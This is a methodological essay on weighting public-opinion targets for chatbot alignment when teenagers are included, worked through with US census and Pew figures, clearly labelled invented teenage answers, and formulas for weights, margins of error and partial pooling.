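The weight w is the share of the population aged 13 and over that is 13 to 17. Summing the estimates in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Annual Estimates of the Resident Population by Single Year of Age* (2025) gives 21.9 million people aged 13 to 17 in 2024, out of 288.9 million aged 13 and over. That makes w about 0.076, a little higher than the 7% in the earlier examples. The Bureau's *National Population by Characteristics* page has a newer edition of the table, with estimates up to July 2025.

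With this weight, the pooled share for "OK" is 19 + 0.076 × 26, or about 21%. Including American teenagers in proportion to their numbers therefore raises the share by two percentage points. If the two groups counted equally (w = 0.5), it would be 32%.

"Not OK" stays ahead in both cases, with 58% and 47.5%. "OK" would take the lead only if w were above 0.80, which would mean giving each teenager's answer as much weight as about 50 adults' answers. Pooling is therefore not a sensible method for a developer who wants teenagers' views to decide this question.

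Using parents in place of all adults is a weakness, because most adults aren't raising a teenager. Parents' views also differ by age. Among those under 50, 20% were OK with emotional support, compared with 13% of those aged 50 and over. If the true figure for all adults were 16% instead of 19%, the pooled share would fall by 2.8 points, more than including teenagers added. In a pooled US target, an error in the adults' figures shifts the result about 12 times as much as an equal error in the teenagers'.

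### Pooled or separate targets

If the aim is to estimate what people aged 13 and over think, the pooled figure of 21% is correct, even though including teenagers changed it little. The pooled figure is the right target for public issues such as immigration.

Of the two pooled figures, 21% is a poor guide to how a chatbot should treat 15-year-olds and 32% isn't much better, because neither describes what teenagers want or what parents want. Publishing 19% and 45% side by side shows a disagreement that pooling hides. A developer could then address it, for example by asking both groups whether parents should be able to switch emotional support off.

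Separate targets cost more because the minors' sample has to be large enough to give reliable estimates by itself. Applying them in a product also requires predicting which users are minors, and those predictions are sometimes wrong. Testing is easier because a developer can ask the model how it would treat a 15-year-old and compare its answer with teenagers' answers, without knowing any user's age.

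So where minors are a small part of the population, the choice between a pooled and a separate target matters much more than whether w is 0.07 or 0.08. If a developer announces that its pooled target now includes teenagers, the target may have barely changed.

### Weights by population, use and stake

Some developers will still need a single pooled target, and there are several ways to choose its weight.

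Population weights count each person once, so the main choice is the minimum age. Starting at 7, the youngest age at which a standard questionnaire makes sense, would raise the minors' share in the United States from 7.6% to about 15%. The share also changes over time. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Populations in All Age Groups Growing in the South* (2026), the number of under-18s fell by 2.4% between 2020 and 2025, while the number of people aged 65 and over grew by 16.2%. The share also varies by state (the median age is 32.6 in Utah and 44.9 in Maine), so a target for one state needs its own w.

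User weights count only people who use chatbots. Pew found that 64% of teenagers and 49% of adults use them, which works out to about 14 million teenage users and 131 million adult users, so w is about 0.097. Counting only daily users gives about 0.087. Both weights are close to the population weight because teenagers' higher use doesn't make up for their small numbers.

Developers' own usage data, an alternative to surveys, can leave minors out. OpenAI's 2025 analysis of how people use ChatGPT, for instance, excluded users who had given an age under 18. A builder who took user weights from such data would set w to zero without noticing. Teenagers who had claimed to be adults would remain in the data and be counted as adults.

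Weighting by the number of messages would be worse for this question. A lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot for four hours a day would count many times as much as one who tried it twice, so the people most likely to depend on it would have the most say about whether it should comfort them.

Stake weights give more influence to the people whom a decision affects most. If each minor's answer counts s times as much as an adult's, the weight becomes

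w′ = s·w / (s·w + 1 − w)

With s = 3, the US weight rises from 0.076 to about 0.20. The value of s expresses a judgement about what minors are owed, so no survey can measure it. It also differs from the Convention's "due weight", which adults apply when they act on the results. A developer that uses stake weights should publish s and also report the result without it.

The effect of each method depends on a country's age structure. People aged 13 to 17 make up roughly 5% of the population aged 13 and over in Japan, which has one of the world's oldest populations, and roughly 20% in Uganda, which has one of the youngest. These shares are rounded, and anyone building a national target should calculate them from the country's single-year population tables. The table below applies the American parents' answers, the invented teenage answers and the US rates of chatbot use to all three countries,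 so only the age structure differs.

| Weighting | Japan: w and share "OK" | United States: w and share "OK" | Uganda: w and share "OK" |
|---|---|---|---|
| By population | 0.05; 20% | 0.08; 21% | 0.20; 24% |
| By users | 0.06; 21% | 0.10; 22% | 0.25; 25% |
| By stake (s = 3) | 0.14; 23% | 0.20; 24% | 0.43; 30% |
| Equal groups | 0.50; 32% | 0.50; 32% | 0.50; 32% |

Weights based on real users could be very different for Uganda, since far fewer people there are online. But the population row shows that leaving out teenagers causes a larger error in a young country. If teenagers differ from adults by the same amount in both countries, a global project's adults-only rule will distort its Ugandan target about four times as much as its Japanese one.

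Equal group weights produce the same result in every country, but each teenager's answer would count as much as the answers of about 19 adults in Japan, 12 in the United States and 4 in Uganda.

### Why equal weights predicted surveys better

Recent evidence seems to favour equal weights. Wu and colleagues combined their language models' guesses about demographic groups using population weights, equal weights and a method that gave slightly more weight to smaller groups. They then compared each result with the real national answers.

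Equal weights worked best overall, by a small margin. With one model, the average error was 0.2757 for equal weights and 0.2835 for population weights, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. Across the four models, equal weights reduced the error on the full set of questions by 0.5% to 3%. On a smaller set of health and environment questions, one model did about equally well with either method.

The likely reason is that the models' guesses were worse for larger groups. Suppose one group makes up 80% of a country and another 20%, and half of each would answer "yes". A model guesses 70% for the large group and 50% for the small one. Population weights give 66% and equal weights give 60%. The equal-weight result is closer to the true 50% only because it relies less on the bad guess. Wu and colleagues point out that this pattern doesn't explain why larger groups have larger errors, or show that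 equal weights are always best.

A developer with real survey answers doesn't have this problem. If both groups' figures in the worked example were accurate, weighting the groups by population would give the correct national result by definition, and weighting them equally would be off by 0.42 × 0.26, or about 0.11.

The finding also can't show that equal weights are fair to minors, because the method had no under-18 age band to receive an equal share. Wu and colleagues write that equal weighting "is not a universal fairness rule".

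Fairness also depends on how a developer draws the groups. Wu and Bodhwani note that splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence even though nobody's opinion has changed. In the worked example, equal weights for adults and teenagers put "OK" at 32%. If the developer instead divides the adults into Pew's four age bands and all four give the same answers, teenagers become one group in five and "OK" falls to 24%. Splitting the teenagers into 13–14 and 15–17 then makes them two groups in six and raises "OK" to 28%.

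Weighting groups equally can still be a reasonable choice when a developer wants to keep a large group from outweighing a small one. But the result is a deliberately adjusted measure of public opinion, so the developer shouldn't label it "what people aged 13 and over think". The developer should also define the groups before seeing the answers.

### How a perfect match can hide errors

In the earlier example from Wu and Bodhwani, a perfect overall match hid an error of 0.6 in each of two equal groups. When one group is small, the errors no longer have to be the same size. For the pooled match to be perfect, they only have to satisfy

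(1 − w) · error for adults = w · error for minors

With w = 0.076, an error of 0.6 for teenagers needs an opposite error of only 0.05 for adults. Suppose a developer asks a model to answer the question first as American teenagers and then as American adults:

| Answer | Teenagers (invented) | Model as teenagers | Adults (Pew's parents) | Model as adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK | 45% | 0% | 19% | 23% |
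| Not OK | 35% | 95% | 60% | 55% |
| Unsure | 20% | 5% | 21% | 22% |

The model's pooled answers match the pooled target except for rounding, and its answers for adults are also quite close. But its answers for teenagers show almost all of them opposing something that 45% of them accept, and this error is visible only in a comparison with the teenagers' own answers.

Even that comparison can miss an error if it consists of a single score. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group that splits 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers, and a model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The total variation distance (TV) is only 0.1, but the model leaves out an answer that one person in ten gives. For minors, the missing answer could come from the few who have had a bad experience with a chatbot, so developers should check the rare answers as well as the TV.

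### Sampling error in small age groups

A small sample of minors can be enough for a pooled target because w reduces their sampling error along with their influence. With 100 teenagers, the margin of error would be about 13 points, which is far too large for a separate target but would add only about 1 point of uncertainty to the pooled US result.

For an answer with share p in a sample of n people, the margin of error is approximately

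1.96 × √(k · p(1 − p)/n)

Here k is the design effect, which measures how much precision the survey loses through weighting and sample design. For 1,458 randomly chosen teenagers and an evenly split question, the formula gives 2.6 points when k is 1. Pew reports 3.3 points, so k is about 1.65 for its survey, which is about as precise as a simple random sample of 880 teenagers.

The margin of error grows as the groups get smaller. For the 279 Black teenagers in the survey, Pew reports a margin of 7.8 points. If the sample were divided evenly among the five ages, there would be about 290 respondents aged 15, with a margin of about 7 points. Matching the overall margin of 3.3 points for each age would take five times as many teenagers. At Pew's completion rate, that would mean inviting about 17,600 parents instead of 3,516.

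Most developers will find it more practical to combine ages. Two bands, 13–14 and 15–17, would preserve the largest known difference in chatbot use among teenagers. Another option is partial pooling, which moves a small group's result towards the average of a larger one:

estimate = λ · own result + (1 − λ) · result for all teenagers

λ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

In this formula, σ is the standard error of the small group's result (its margin of error divided by 1.96), and τ is the typical size of real differences between ages. Suppose 53% of 15-year-olds in the sample choose "OK", compared with 45% of all teenagers. If σ is 3.8 points and τ is 4, λ is about 0.53 and the estimate for 15-year-olds is 49%.

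Partial pooling reduces noise, but the result depends on τ, which the builder has to estimate or assume. If real differences between ages are larger than the value used, partial pooling will hide some of them. Wu and Bodhwani accept the method as long as researchers state their pooling assumptions. Publishing the unadjusted 53% is also sensible.

### A one-page record

Wu and Bodhwani propose that researchers in this field report, at minimum, what kind of pluralism they claim, whose answers define success, how they collected those answers and the model's, and which measure they used. For subgroups, the proposed standard also includes the number of respondents and the uncertainty.

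The model's answers need this much detail because the probability of the first word, the frequency of answers over many attempts, and a percentage that the model states about itself can all differ. A target that involves minors also needs entries for ages, proxies and any questions that the developer didn't leave to opinion. For the worked example, the record could look like this:

| Entry | Worked example |
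|---|---|
| Purpose | Demonstrating the effect of weights; unsuitable for training or testing a model |
| Intended population | US residents aged 13 and over |
| Ages covered | Parents of 13- to 17-year-olds; no real answers from anyone under 18 |
| Source and date | Adults: Pew, September–October 2025, 1,401 parents who had heard of chatbots. Teenagers: invented |
| Question | Whether parents would be OK with their own teen getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot |
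| Proxy | Parents' own wishes stand in for all adults' views; no parent answers for a teenager |
| Weights within groups | Pew's survey weights for parents; none for the invented figures |
| Weights between groups | w = 0.076, from 2024 census estimates; also shown at 0.5 |
| Separate results | Adults 19/60/21; teenagers 45/35/20 |
| Sampling error | About 3 points for parents; not applicable to the invented figures |
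| Model's answers and measure | No model tested; distances between groups are total variation |
| Questions withheld from opinion | Whether to describe methods of self-harm; whether to respond to a threat to life |

The entry on ages covered would stop most misuse of this target, since anyone who reads it will see that the teenagers are invented. In a real project, the developer should fill in the last entry before the survey starts and give the reason for each question it withholds. Otherwise, it could wait for the results, then withhold every question on which teenagers disagreed with it and claim that those questions concern welfare.
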